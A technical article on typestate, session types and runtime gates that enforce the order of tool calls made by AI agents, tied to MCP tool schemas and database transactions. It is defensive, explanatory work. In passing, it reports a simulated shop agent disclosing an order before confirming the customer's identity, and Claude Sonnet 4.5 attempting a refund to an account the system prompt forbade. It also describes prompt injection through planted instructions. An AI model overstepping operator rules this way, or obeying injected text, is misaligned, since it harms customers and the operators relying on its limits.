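# Typestate and protocol types for the stateful tools that AI agents call

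## Tools whose calls must come in a certain order

An AI agent is a language model that can operate software tools, such as functions that look up a customer, edit a file or change a database. The model chooses a function and its arguments, and ordinary software runs the function and returns the result. Many tools keep state from one call to the next, so a call can be correct at one moment and an error at another. For example, a program must open a file before writing to it, and a customer-service agent should establish who is asking before reading out an order. A database transaction, which is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, must end with either a commit, which makes the changes permanent, or a rollback, which discards them.

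Programming languages have long had ways to enforce the order of calls. One of them, typestate, records the current state of a file or a transaction in its type, so that a compiler can reject, before it runs, a program that makes calls in the wrong order. An agent usually does not supply a complete program to check, because the model picks each call after seeing what the previous one returned. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have tried to guarantee as much about call order as they can without a complete program.

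### The agent loop

Engineers call the program around the model the scaffold. It runs a loop, which Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out roughly as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's message and a list of tool definitions.
2. The model replies with text, or with one or more tool calls. A tool call is a piece of structured text that gives the name of a tool and its arguments.
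3. The scaffold reads the call, runs the tool and collects the result.
4. The scaffold sends the conversation back to the model with the result added, and the model replies again.
5. The loop stops when a reply contains no further call, or when something else ends it, such as a length limit or a refusal.

The model receives a tool's definition and results but never its code, and it runs nothing itself, so every effect on the outside world happens in step 3. A developer can add a gate at that step, which is code that lets a call through only if the call is legal at that moment. The exception is tools that the model's provider runs on its own machines, as Anthropic does for web search and fetching web pages, among others. These tools have usually finished by the time the developer's scaffold receives the reply.

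The trace is the sequence of calls that the scaffold has carried out so far, with their arguments and results. Whether the next call is legal depends on the trace.

### What a tool definition checks

Developers describe tools in JSON, a text format for structured data, and they state what arguments a tool accepts in JSON Schema, a notation for the permitted shape of a JSON document. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to models, works this way. (The "protocol" in its name is a format for messages. In the study of typestate a protocol is something else: the states a tool can be in, the calls legal in each state, and the state each call leads to.) In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) prescribes, a tool for changing a customer record inside a transaction could have this definition:

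```json
{
  "name": "update",
  "description": "Change one field of a customer record in an open transaction",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "transaction_id": { "type": "string" },
      "customer_id": { "type": "integer" },
      "field": { "type": "string", "enum": ["email", "phone", "address"] },
      "value": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["transaction_id", "customer_id", "field", "value"],
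    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

This definition catches many errors in a call, such as a misspelled tool name, a customer number written as a word, a missing transaction, or an attempt to change a field that is not on the list. Some providers also prevent the model from producing such calls. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that limits the model, as it produces its reply piece by piece, to pieces that keep the arguments valid under the schema. With that setting on, the call always names a real tool and its arguments always have the right types.

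A JSON Schema validator can't check whether a call comes at the right time. Suppose the model sends an `update` for transaction `tx_81`, commits the transaction, then sends the same `update` again. The first update is legal and the second is not, but their text is identical, so the validator has to treat them alike. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), the current draft of an internet standard for the notation, requires that equivalent inputs get the same result and forbids a validation keyword from accepting or rejecting an input based on anything besides the schema and that input. It allows a separate check that consults outside data, but places that check outside the standard. A more careful schema therefore can't solve the problem. The notation's own guide, *What is a schema?*, says that complex formats are likely to need a second phase of validation, probably written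 in a general-purpose programming language.

The field `transaction_id` might seem to help, because it holds a handle, a text identifier for one particular transaction, which the model doesn't have until `begin` returns it. MCP now relies on this pattern. Until its revision of July 2026, the standard had sessions, which a server could use to express an order, for example by listing `query` only after the model had called `connect_database`. But clients disagreed about how long a session lasted. Some opened a new one for every call, which destroyed the server's state before the next call arrived. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, proposed dropping sessions, and the maintainers adopted the proposal. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the change and recommended that servers that need state create an explicit handle and have the model pass it back as an argument.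 A server must now list `query` from the start, and a call without a valid connection identifier fails with an error that directs the model to `connect_database`.

This steers the model towards the right order without enforcing it. The schema requires only a string, so it accepts an invented identifier or one for a transaction that ended an hour ago. Only the server can catch these errors, by looking up the identifier and checking the state of whatever it refers to. The definition also doesn't declare that `query` needs the output of `connect_database`. As Alexander concedes, the model has to infer this from names and descriptions.

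MCP has no separate error category for out-of-order calls. It distinguishes malformed requests and unknown tools from errors that arise when a tool runs. Under the specification, clients should pass errors of the second kind to the model so that it can correct itself. An out-of-order call is also of the second kind, under what the specification calls business logic, if the tool's author wrote a check for it.

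### Three protocols

The usual way to write down a protocol is as a finite-state machine. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, a paper on a Python library of that name for building agents, gives a definition that fits tools well. A protocol is a tuple *P* = (*S*, *A*, *s*₀, *F*, *δ*), where

- *S* is a finite set of states and *A* a finite set of actions, here tool calls;
- *s*₀ is the state at the start;
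- *F* is a subset of *S*, the final states, in which a run may properly end;
- *δ* gives, for a state and a call, the set of states that may come next. Where *δ* has no value, the call is illegal in that state.

To check a trace, the machine starts in *s*₀ and looks up each call in turn. If the current state has no entry for the call, the trace is illegal. Otherwise the machine moves to the next state. The machine stores only its current state, so checking each call takes one lookup however long the trace has become.

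A file is the simplest case:

| State | Call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| unopened | open | open |
| open | read | open |
| open | write | open |
| open | close | closed |

The final states are *unopened* and *closed*, since an agent that never opens the file has broken no rule. The trace `open, read, write, close` is legal, but `open, close, write` is illegal because the table has no row for `write` in the state *closed*.

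In a customer-records service the next state depends on the result of a call as well as on its name:

| State | Call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| unauthenticated | authenticate (credentials accepted) | authenticated |
| unauthenticated | authenticate (credentials refused) | unauthenticated |
| authenticated | query | authenticated |

Here *δ* gives two possible states for `authenticate`, and the service's answer determines which one applies. A run may end in either state. The trace `authenticate (refused), authenticate (accepted), query` is legal, but `authenticate (refused), query` is not. A check that only searched for `authenticate` would accept the second trace, so a trace has to include results.

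Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a failure of this kind in a simulated online shop. The shop's policy required the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. When a customer gave an order number and asked to return a digital camera, the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without first confirming the customer's identity, even though a second model was monitoring its output for policy breaches. The rule Kamath and colleagues wrote to prevent this is stricter than the table above. It requires an earlier successful identity lookup, and it also requires that the customer found in that lookup owns the order.

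The third protocol is the database transaction:

| State | Call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | begin | active |
| active | update | active |
| active | commit | ended |
| active | rollback | ended |

A run may end in *idle* or *ended*. The trace `begin, update, update, commit` is legal. The trace `begin, update` is illegal if the agent then reports success to the user and stops. Both calls were legal when the model made them, but the run ended in *active*, with a change that was neither committed nor rolled back. This breaks a completion rule, which requires that something begun be finished, rather than an order rule such as "authenticate before query".

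Each table describes one file, one login or one transaction. An agent with two files open needs two copies of the file state machine, and something has to match each call to the right copy.

Authors differ on the details of such machines. Sikaroudi's library, for example, rejects any protocol in which a final state still allows calls, so the customer-records service would need an explicit last step such as `log_out`. It also rejects protocols with dead ends, which are states from which no sequence of calls leads to a final state.

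### Checking before a run and during it

A static check examines the text of a program before the program runs. A runtime check examines each operation as it comes up. Three lines of Python show the difference:

```python
f = open("report.txt", "w")
f.close()
f.write("done")
```

Python checks at run time, so it opens the file, closes it, and raises an error only when it reaches the third line. A static checker given the file protocol would reject the program before it ran. Because it checks every path through the code, it would also catch a misplaced `close` in a branch that rarely runs. However, when it cannot determine which branch a program will take, it may reject a program that would have run correctly.

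A runtime check uses actual values, so it doesn't have to approximate them. But it covers only the current run, and if it rejects the fourth call, the first three have already taken effect. In the transaction protocol, this can leave a transaction open with pending changes that a later call must commit or roll back.

The scaffold and the tools are ordinary programs, and a static checker can examine them like any others. The model's side of the exchange is different. Typestate and its relatives assume that every party is a program that a type checker can examine, as Sikaroudi points out, and a language model is not one, so the check on its calls has to take place while it runs. (The case changes when a model writes out a whole program first and the scaffold runs that, since there is then a text to check.)

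### The model as an arbitrary caller

It is safest for a gate to assume nothing about the model, and Kamath and colleagues build this into their mathematics. Their agent has three parts. The model is any function from non-empty strings to non-empty strings. The tool runner takes the current state of the tools, a tool's name and its arguments, and returns an output and a new state. The runtime, which corresponds to the scaffold, turns the model's strings into calls and the outputs back into strings. Any property proved of the whole system must therefore come from the tool runner and the runtime, so it holds for every model, including one that a developer substitutes later.

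The assumption limits what can count as a guarantee. A rule that holds only as long as the model follows it is not guaranteed, because the model's next reply can break it. The assumption does not imply anything about how often models get the order wrong. A capable model may follow a protocol almost always, and a developer may be content with that.

Security is another reason to take the assumption literally. Agents read web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote, and an attacker can plant instructions there for the model to follow. This is called prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the risk can be managed but never fully removed. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes systems built on language models as "inherently confusable" and says the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. It recommends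 using deterministic safeguards, which contain no language model, to limit what the system can do.

By this standard, a rule in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions placed before the conversation, is a request. In Kamath and colleagues' simulated shop, the system prompt told the agent to send refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong model at the time, tried to make the payment. That rule concerned an argument to a tool call, but a rule about the order of calls is also a request if it appears only in the system prompt. Offering the model only the tools that are legal in the current state turns such a rule, in Sikaroudi's phrase, "from a request into a property of the interface".

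Developers run into this problem in everyday work. On a forum for LangGraph, a library for building agents, a user named Eniola asked in *Best Practices for Enforcing Tool Call Order in LangGraph?* how to guarantee that an insurance agent enrols people only after showing them the available plans and the details of the one they want. The code in the answer puts the check inside the enrolment tool. The tool for viewing details adds each plan to a record, and the enrolment tool checks that record. If it refuses, it returns the name of the missing call so that the model can make it and try again. The system prompt also states the order, which should prevent some refusals, but the check does not depend on it. A comment adds that the model should not issue several calls in one reply, since calls made together cannot read each other's entries in the record.

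Even so, the code does not guarantee that the customer sees a plan's details. It records the plan as reviewed when the tool returns those details to the model, and showing them to the customer is again left to the model.

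## Typestate and session types

In most programming languages, the type of a value never changes. A file object has the type `File` whether it is unopened, open or closed, so an ordinary type checker accepts a call to `write` in all three states. Strom and Yemini's *Typestate* (1986) defines typestate as a refinement of type. An object's type determines which operations a program may ever apply to it, and its typestate determines which of those the program may apply in a particular context.

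Typestate came out of work on security. *Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security* (Strom, 1983) introduced it for NIL, a language that IBM used to prototype communications software and distributed operating systems. NIL programs sent messages between processes, and an efficient compiler could pass a message as a pointer, without copying it. This fails if the sender keeps using a message it has already sent, because another process now holds the memory. NIL therefore attached a state machine to every type. A message with two fields had five states, ranging from *uninitialized* to *all init*, in which both fields had values. The `send` operation required *all init* and left the sender's variable *uninitialized*. The compiler could refuse any program that sent a message twice, discarded one it had sent, or read a field before filling it, and the compiled program needed very few run-time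 checks.

### The rules for calls and branches

A typestate system gives each type

- a finite set of states, ordered so that one of them is the lowest;
- for each operation, the state that the operation requires and the state in which it leaves the object. An operation that can end in several ways, such as success and failure, has a resulting state for each.

The compiler determines one state for each variable at each point in the program text. Whenever execution reaches that point, by any path, the variable is in that state. The 1986 paper calls this state a "static invariant property of each variable name", in a passage that *Typestate Checking for Actionscript 3* (Liu and Shan, 2010) quotes for its own checker for a computer game.

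In the notation of present-day type systems, let Γ be the compiler's record, so that Γ(x) is the state of the variable x, and let m : s → s′ mean that operation m requires state s and results in state s′. The rule for a call is then

```
  Γ(x) = s        m : s → s′
 ─────────────────────────────
    Γ ⊢ x.m() ⊣ Γ[x ↦ s′]
```

The conditions are above the line and the conclusion is below it. If the conditions hold, the call `x.m()` is legal under the record Γ, and it updates the record only by moving x to state s′. If m has no transition from s, the rule does not apply and the compiler rejects the program. The compiler checks each statement using the record left by the previous one.

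Where two branches meet, the compiler has two records and must go on with one:

```
  Γ ⊢ A ⊣ Γ₁        Γ ⊢ B ⊣ Γ₂
 ──────────────────────────────────
  Γ ⊢ if c then A else B ⊣ Γ₁ ⊓ Γ₂
```

The symbol ⊓ stands for the greatest lower bound of two states, which is the highest state that is no higher than either of them. The compiler computes it separately for each variable. In Strom's account, a program moves up the order by acquiring resources and down by releasing them, and it must always be able to move down through operations that need no further arguments and cannot fail. In the file protocol, *closed* is the lowest state. *Unopened* and *open* lie above it, and neither lies above the other, since no call leads from *open* back to *unopened*. So *open* ⊓ *open* is *open*, but *open* ⊓ *unopened* is *closed*.

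When the states differ, the compiler inserts the operations that bring each branch down to the common state. For an open file that operation is `close`. For an active transaction it would be `rollback`, since a `commit` can fail.

*TypeState Note*, a reader's notes on the 1986 paper, gives two conditions for a correct execution. Every operand must be in the required state before each operation, and every object must be back in its lowest state when the program ends. The second condition is a completion rule, which the compiler meets by inserting operations.

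### A ten-line program

Here is a program that writes a report, in a made-up language with typestate:

```
 1  f = File("report.txt")
 2  if urgent:
 3      f.open()
 4      f.write("URGENT")
 5  else:
 6      f.open()
 7      log("routine report")
 8  f.write(summary)
 9  f.close()
10  log("done")
```

The compiler accepts it. Now suppose that line 6 reads `log("no heading")` instead, so that only the first branch opens the file. The compiler's record for `f` after each line is as follows:

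| After line | Both branches open the file | Only the first branch opens it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unopened | unopened |
| 2 | unopened | unopened |
| 3 | open | open |
| 4 | open | open |
| 5 (start of the other branch) | unopened | unopened |
| 6 | open | unopened |
| 7 | open | unopened |
| branches meet | open ⊓ open = open | open ⊓ unopened = closed |
| 8 | open | rejected: no `write` in *closed* |
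| 9 | closed | |
| 10 | closed | |

At line 5 the compiler restores the record it had before the first branch, because a run takes only one branch. It doesn't need the value of `urgent` to do this. The 1983 version of NIL would have rejected the altered program where the branches met, because it required them to agree exactly. It took a greatest lower bound only on entry to exception handlers, where Strom thought exact agreement would fill programs with clean-up code.

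The start of a loop is also a meeting point, because execution can reach it from the code before it or from the end of the loop's body. If the body writes a line and then closes the file, the compiler combines *open* with *closed*, gets *closed*, and rejects the `write`. A test with a one-line report would miss this error.

Suppose a program opens a file only if `urgent` is true, does something unrelated, and then tests `urgent` again before writing and closing. No run of this program breaks the protocol, but after the first test the compiler has the file recorded as *closed*, so it rejects the write. Strom defended such rejections, arguing that there was always a clearer way to write the program and that anyone who later changed `urgent` between the two tests would introduce a real fault.

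Ten years later, Strom and Yellin (1993) proposed a less strict checker in *Extending Typestate Checking Using Conditional Liveness Analysis*. They describe the workaround that NIL and its successor Hermes required as inconvenient and inflexible, and note that it also added a run-time check. No algorithm can decide exactly whether a program uses a variable before giving it a value, so every checker has to approximate, but theirs approximates more closely. It works backwards through the program and records what must be true for the rest to work. In the file example, it would note just before the second test that the file must be open *if `urgent` is true*. Further back, it would find that the first test ensures this, and it would accept the program. Strom and Yellin worked the method out for uninitialised variables and considered it straightforward to extend to other typestates. To keep it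 fast, they allowed only conditions that join simple statements about variables' values with "and", never "or".

A gate never needs ⊓, since only one branch has actually happened by the time a call reaches it.

### From variables to objects

NIL had no pointers that a programmer could copy, so two variables never referred to the same message. Object-oriented programs often copy references, and a call through one reference can change the object's state, making the state a checker has recorded for another reference out of date. These programs also have subclasses, and objects that contain other objects with their own protocols.

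DeLine and Fähndrich (2004) extended the technique to such programs in *Typestates for objects*. Their method checks each piece of code using only the declarations of the methods it calls, and it lets a subclass add states to those of its parent. They built it into Fugue, a checker for C# and other languages on Microsoft's .NET platform. *The Fugue protocol checker* (DeLine and Fähndrich, 2004) shows how a programmer specifies a protocol by annotating methods. For a network socket, the annotation `[ChangesState("raw", "connected")]` on `Connect` declares a transition, and `[InState("connected")]` on `Send` declares that the socket must be connected before the call and stays connected after it. If a program sends data on a new socket, Fugue reports the socket's actual and expected states and adds "did you forget to call Socket.Connect?" The insurance agent's enrolment tool gave the model a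 similar hint at run time.

Fugue can also tie the state of an object to the states of its parts. In one example, a class that fetches web pages is *open* exactly when the socket inside it is *connected*. Fugue then checks that other code calls the class's methods in the right order and that the class uses its socket correctly. Many tools that agents call have the same structure, with a database connection or a network session inside. Fugue was fast enough for daily use, checking the 13,385 methods in .NET's main library in under a minute on a Pentium 4. It also found several errors in an internal Microsoft Research website.

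In Fugue, states are annotations on an ordinary class. *First-Class State Change in Plaid* (Sunshine, Naden and colleagues, 2011) makes them part of the language itself. A Plaid programmer defines each state separately, with its own data and methods, and a method can change an object from one state to another. A closed file therefore needs no `write` method and no field for the operating system's file number, which is meaningless once the file is closed.

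### Results that choose the next state

A static checker can't determine in advance whether the customer-records service will accept a login, but it can require the program to inspect the result of `authenticate` before doing anything else with the service.

Mungo, a checker for Java, works like this. Kouzapas, Dardha and colleagues (2017), in *Typechecking Protocols with Mungo and StMungo*, give it a small language for protocols, which the programmer writes in a separate file and links to a class. In that language the records service looks like this:

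```
enum Login { ACCEPTED, REFUSED }

typestate RecordsProtocol {
  Unauthenticated = {
    Login authenticate(String): <ACCEPTED: Authenticated,
                                 REFUSED: Unauthenticated>,
    void disconnect(): end }
  Authenticated = {
    Record query(int): Authenticated,
    void disconnect(): end }
}
```

Curly brackets hold the methods that the caller may choose from in a state. Angle brackets hold the states that the object may choose from, one for each value that the method can return. The state `end` allows no further calls. Mungo expects every object to reach it, so the protocol needs a `disconnect` that the original table did not have. The following client passes the check:

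```java
switch (records.authenticate(password)) {
  case ACCEPTED:
    records.query(4711);
    records.disconnect();
    break;
  case REFUSED:
    records.disconnect();
    break;
}
```

Between the call to `authenticate` and the `switch`, Mungo treats the service as being in neither state, and no method is available. Inside each `case`, the state is known again. Mungo would reject the program if the programmer moved the query into the `REFUSED` branch, or made it right after the call to `authenticate` without the `switch`.

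Mungo works backwards from the end of the program, whereas NIL's compiler worked forwards. It infers which calls the program will make on each object, then checks that the declared protocol permits all of them. Where the program branches, it collects the calls that either branch needs. In the altered report program, one branch needs the file to accept `open` at first and the other needs it to accept `write`. A new file accepts only `open`, so Mungo reaches the same result as the table above.

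The check covers only the results that the protocol lists. Mungo assumes that no method throws an exception, which Kouzapas and colleagues acknowledge is unsound. To cover a possible timeout of the login server, a developer has to add it as a third value of `Login` and give it a next state. A gate likewise has to assign the service a state after a call that returned nothing useful.

### Session types

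Typestate describes an object that waits for someone to call it. Two programs that communicate over a network both act, and each has to know when to speak and when to listen. A session type describes the order, direction and kind of the messages on such a channel. Gay, Gesbert and colleagues (2015), in *Modular Session Types for Objects*, give a minimal example:

```
!Int . ?Bool . end
```

The program at this end of the channel must send an integer (`!`), then receive a Boolean (`?`), and then stop. The program at the other end has the type `?Int . !Bool . end`, which swaps the sends and receives, so each side receives when the other sends.

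Protocols with choices and repetition need a little more notation. The client's side of the database transaction could be

```
T = !Begin . U
U = ⊕{ update:   !Change . ?Result . U,
       commit:   end,
       rollback: end }
```

The sign ⊕ means that this side picks one of the labels and tells the other side which. The server's type has & in the same place, so the server must be ready for any of them. After an update the client is back at U, and only `commit` and `rollback` lead to `end`, so a client whose code stops after an update does not have this type. The records service also makes a choice when it accepts or refuses the client's credentials, so the client's type needs an & after sending them to handle either result. This & is the counterpart of Mungo's angle brackets.

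Session types thus describe a protocol in more detail than typestate does. Typestate treats `update` as one step from *active* to *active*, while a session type treats it as a label, a message out and a message back, so a client that sends its next request before reading the result breaks the protocol. A typestate checker examines the code that uses an object, whereas a session type checker examines each program separately against its own side of the protocol. The theory guarantees that programs that pass will communicate without errors when connected. If the client is a language model, a type checker can supply only the server's half of this guarantee.

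Gay and colleagues combined the two ideas by considering objects that store a channel in a field. Suppose the channel has the type `!Int . ?Bool . end`, and the object has a method `m` that sends the integer and a method `n` that receives the Boolean reply. Other code must then call `m` before `n`, so the channel's protocol gives the object a typestate. In their language, each class describes its permitted calls in a notation modelled on session types. Channels are also objects, with methods that send and receive. They proved that in any program the type checker accepts, the calls on every object follow the protocol of its class. Since sending and receiving are calls, the messages on every channel follow its session type too.

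Their main example is a file with stricter rules than the one used here. After opening it, a program must call `hasNext` to check whether any data is left, and may call `read` only if there is. The checker rejects a program that reads immediately after successfully opening the file, or that tries to close a file it failed to open. The program may store the result of `open` and examine it later, as long as it makes no call on the file in between.

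StMungo, a companion tool to Mungo, automatically translates a protocol's messages into method calls, and it handles protocols with more than two parties. Kouzapas and colleagues give an example that would suit a team of AI agents. A researcher asks a travel agent for a flight, receives a quote, and sends the price to a finance office, which approves or refuses. If the office approves, the travel agent sends the researcher a ticket and the finance office an invoice. Another tool extracts the researcher's part from the description of the whole exchange, leaving out the invoice and its payment. StMungo turns this part into a typestate with seven numbered states and an `end`. One state has a single method, which receives the finance office's decision, and the result, `APPROVE` or `REFUSE`, determines the next state. Kouzapas and colleagues also used the tools to check an email client, which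 they ran against Gmail's server.

### Preconditions and postconditions

Programmers described methods with contracts long before typestate. A precondition must be true when a program calls a method, and a postcondition is what the method guarantees will be true when it returns. A typestate transition is a very restricted contract, in which each condition can mention only a state name from a short list.

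Mota, Giunti and Ravara (2022), in *On using VeriFast, VerCors, Plural, and KeY to check object usage*, show what the restriction costs and what it saves. They wrote the protocol of a file reader for several checkers, including VeriFast, which checks contracts and has no typestates built in. So they gave the reader an extra field, an integer that recorded its state, and mentioned that field in every contract. Simplified, the contract for `eof`, which tests for the end of the file, is

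```
eof()
  requires   state = OPENED  and  remaining = r
  ensures    state = OPENED  and  remaining = r
             and  result = (r = 0)
```

The conditions on `state` are the typestate. The rest goes beyond typestate because it relates the returned value to the number of bytes left in the file, and a finite list of states can't count bytes in files of arbitrary length. Contracts can also relate one value to another, as in the simulated shop's rule that the customer who logged in must own the order.

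With contracts, however, the programmer may have to help with the proof. VeriFast and the similar tool VerCors often need extra lemmas, and assertions at key points in the code, to verify more complex programs. Strom kept typestates simple so that a compiler could generate the statements and prove them by itself.

Fugue falls between the two. Suppose a network connection has *n* settings, some of which a program must fill in before connecting. Tracking which settings are filled in would take 2ⁿ named states, so Fugue allows the state to be a record with one true-or-false entry per setting. It also lets programmers replace the standard check on a method with their own code, which Fugue runs during its analysis. DeLine and Fähndrich used this to check the database queries in a program's text and report a request for a nonexistent column before the program ran. But when arbitrary code decides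 which calls are legal, Fugue can no longer guarantee anything about their order.

Frama-C, a collection of program analysers for C, has a plug-in that translates a typestate specification into contracts and adds code to the program to track the typestate. Frama-C's other analysers then check the result.

### Effects

An effect type describes what running a piece of code may do, apart from the value it returns. A function that changes a customer's address might have the effects {begin, update, commit}. In the simplest systems, a larger function's effects are the union of the effects of all the functions it calls.

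The set of effects in an effect type has no order. A function that begins a transaction, updates a record and commits has the same set as one that tries to commit first and begin afterwards. The set also doesn't identify which transaction the function commits. It can express that a function never commits anything, whatever state the transaction is in, and typestate cannot directly express this about code as a whole. Like an effect type, the list of tools that a developer gives an agent limits which calls can occur but not their order.

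Some effect systems do keep the order of operations, and they differ from typestate mainly in attaching that information to a piece of code rather than to a value. *Law and Order for Typestate with Borrowing* (Saffrich, Nishida and Thiemann, 2024) puts sequences of operations into the type of the value. Its type for an open file is `Handle[(r|w)*c]`, where the bracketed expression describes all the traces still permitted: any number of reads and writes in any order, followed by one close. After the close, only the empty trace is left, so the program can do nothing more with the file. A function that reads once and then writes once takes a `Handle[rw]`.

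For a finite protocol this carries the same information as a state, since a state can be described by the traces that may follow it. Traces make it easier to hand over part of a protocol. A program can lend a helper function the right to do `(r|w)*` and keep `(r|w)*c` for itself, so the helper can read and write but can't close the file. The checker accepts a division if the original type permits any trace from the helper's part followed by any trace from the owner's part. It would reject a division that let the helper close the file and the owner read it afterwards.

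## Rules about order and rules about completion

An agent breaks an order rule, such as "open before write", by making a particular call, so a gate can enforce the rule by refusing that call. An agent breaks a completion rule by stopping too early, for example with a transaction still open. A gate can't supply the missing `commit` or `rollback` by refusing calls.

### Safety and liveness

The standard definitions of the two kinds of rule come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A property *P* is a set of runs, namely those that obey some rule. Let σ be a run, σᵢ its first *i* states, α any finite beginning of a run, and β any infinite continuation. Then

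```
P is a safety property if
    for every σ not in P, there is an i such that
    for every β, σᵢβ is not in P

P is a liveness property if
    for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P
```

If a run violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. But some continuation of a run could still satisfy a liveness property, whatever the run has done so far.

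"Authenticate before query" is a safety property because once the agent has queried without logging in, a later login doesn't help. "Every transaction that begins must end" is a liveness property, since an agent that has left a transaction open for a thousand steps can still commit it on the next step.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the transaction protocol, the safety part forbids every call that has no row in the table, such as an `update` after a `commit`, and the liveness part requires each `begin` to lead eventually to a `commit` or a `rollback`.

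### What a refusing gate can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties. For example, when an agent calls `begin` to open a transaction, the monitor can't predict whether the run will end immediately afterwards with the transaction still open. To guarantee that no transaction is left unfinished, it would have to block every call to `begin`, which would prevent all transactions.

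Schneider's monitors halt the program, while a tool gate usually returns an error so that the model can try something else. Schneider found that letting a monitor notify the program instead of halting it does not let it enforce any more rules. His example of a rule that monitors can't enforce is that a seller who has taken a customer's money must provide the service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else, but it can't guarantee the service because the seller may do nothing.

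A deadline turns a completion rule into a safety property, but Schneider's monitors still can't guarantee completion. Suppose an agent may make at most 20 calls before ending a transaction. A gate can enforce this by refusing any 21st call other than `commit` or `rollback`. But an agent that stops after five calls never reaches the limit, and its transaction stays open. A 30-second deadline would cover that agent, but the monitors can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after they stop a program.

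Later models allow for such events. Basin et al. (2012) distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) replaces these two classes with a range of levels of control. A gate fully controls whether a tool call goes through, but it can at best observe that time has passed, that the user has closed the window, or that the model has stopped replying.

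### Monitors that hold calls back

A monitor can enforce some completion rules if it can do more than refuse actions. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) describe such a monitor, called an edit automaton. This state machine reads each action the program attempts and may suppress it or insert others. They count a rule as enforced if the resulting actions always obey it and the automaton leaves unchanged any run that already obeyed it.

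For a transaction, the edit automaton holds back `begin` and every `update` while the program continues as if they had succeeded. If the program then calls `commit`, the automaton carries out the whole sequence. If the program stops before `commit`, none of these operations has run, so no transaction is left unfinished.

An edit automaton can't let a program act and then insert a `rollback` if the program stops, because it responds only to attempted actions and a stopped program attempts none. Its output therefore has to be acceptable after every action, in case there are no more. A scaffold can insert the `rollback` because it runs the agent loop, so it can detect when the loop ends and still make calls at that point.

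Holding calls back also works badly when resources overlap. Suppose a program opens file 1, opens file 2, closes file 1, opens file 3, closes file 2, and continues this way forever. It eventually closes every file, but at least one file is always open after the first call. An automaton that held calls back until all files were closed would never release any. Ligatti and colleagues show that this problem disappears if all runs are finite, as an agent's normally are. But if an agent overlapped its files like this for an hour, none of its calls would take effect until the hour was over.

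Another difficulty is that programs use the results of their actions, and agents depend on results more than most programs do. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to have sent an email and then wait for the reply. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) analyses monitors that must return a result for every action, which can still enforce more than safety properties, including some liveness properties. In the database example, a gate could answer an `update` with "queued", but if the agent then reads the same record, the gate has to work out what the record would contain after the update.

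### Affine and linear values

Type systems can also enforce order alone or order together with completion. One way is to treat a handle as something that each operation uses up. An operation that leaves the transaction open returns a new handle, and one that ends it returns none:

```
begin    : ()              → Active
update   : Active, Change  → Active
commit   : Active          → ()
rollback : Active          → ()
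```

A program may use an *affine* value at most once and must use a *linear* value exactly once. Under either discipline, a checker rejects an `update` after a `commit`, because the `commit` has already used the handle. They differ on a program that stops early:

```
t1 = begin()
t2 = update(t1, new_email)
log("done")
```

The program never uses `t2`. This is allowed if handles are affine, but a checker for linear handles rejects the program. To satisfy that checker, the programmer has to pass `t2` to something, and only `commit` and `rollback` take a handle without returning another. Affine handles thus enforce the order rules, and linear handles enforce the completion rule as well. (Ownership in the language Rust is affine, so a Rust program may drop a handle without finishing its protocol.)

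Typestate checkers can require completion without linear handles. *Papaya* (Jakobsen, Ravier and Dardha, 2021) presents a checker for Scala that tracks every object through the whole program. It accepts a program only if each object's remaining protocol is `end` when the main function finishes. In their example, a program must call `setMoney`, `applyInterest` and `getMoney` on a bank account, in that order. Papaya rejects a program that leaves out `getMoney`, even though the calls it does make are in the right order. Other tools are less strict. The contract checker VeriFast checks for resources that C programs never release, but Mota and colleagues report that it always allows such leaks in Java.

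Even a linear type guarantees completion only if the program runs to its end. Papaya requires each loop to contain a branch that exits it, but nothing ensures that the program ever takes that branch. A power cut can also stop a program before it finishes, whatever types it uses.

Linear types are useful in an agent's scaffold. If the scaffold's code holds a transaction as a linear value, every path out of the agent loop must commit it or roll it back, including the path taken when the budget runs out.

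### When the tokens run out

Suppose an agent has to change a customer's email address and phone number in one transaction. It calls `begin`, updates the email address, and then uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may process and produce. The model can't reply again, and the transaction is still in the *active* state.

The transaction protocol has no dead ends, so Sikaroudi's library would accept it on that count. From *active*, both `commit` and `rollback` lead to a final state. In Sikaroudi's words, "a legal continuation to an outcome always exists". But this is a statement about the diagram of states, which has no tokens in it. A run in the same library can end with the status `out_of_budget`, `max_tokens` or `max_turns`, and it can do so in any state. In symbols, the check establishes the first of these statements, while completion needs the second:

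```
for every reachable state s, some path from s leads to a final state
every run reaches a final state
```

The first statement closely resembles Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness, in which every beginning has some continuation that satisfies the rule. An agent can therefore always still complete a protocol that has no dead ends, so there is no call at which a gate could detect that the agent has failed to complete it.

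Developers have several ways to deal with the open transaction:

| Mechanism | What could end the transaction | State once the tokens are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Gate that refuses illegal calls | the model | active |
| Rule against ending the session with a transaction open | the model, after an error message | active |
| Scaffold that rolls back automatically | the scaffold | ended |
| Database that rolls back when the connection drops | the database | active until the connection drops |

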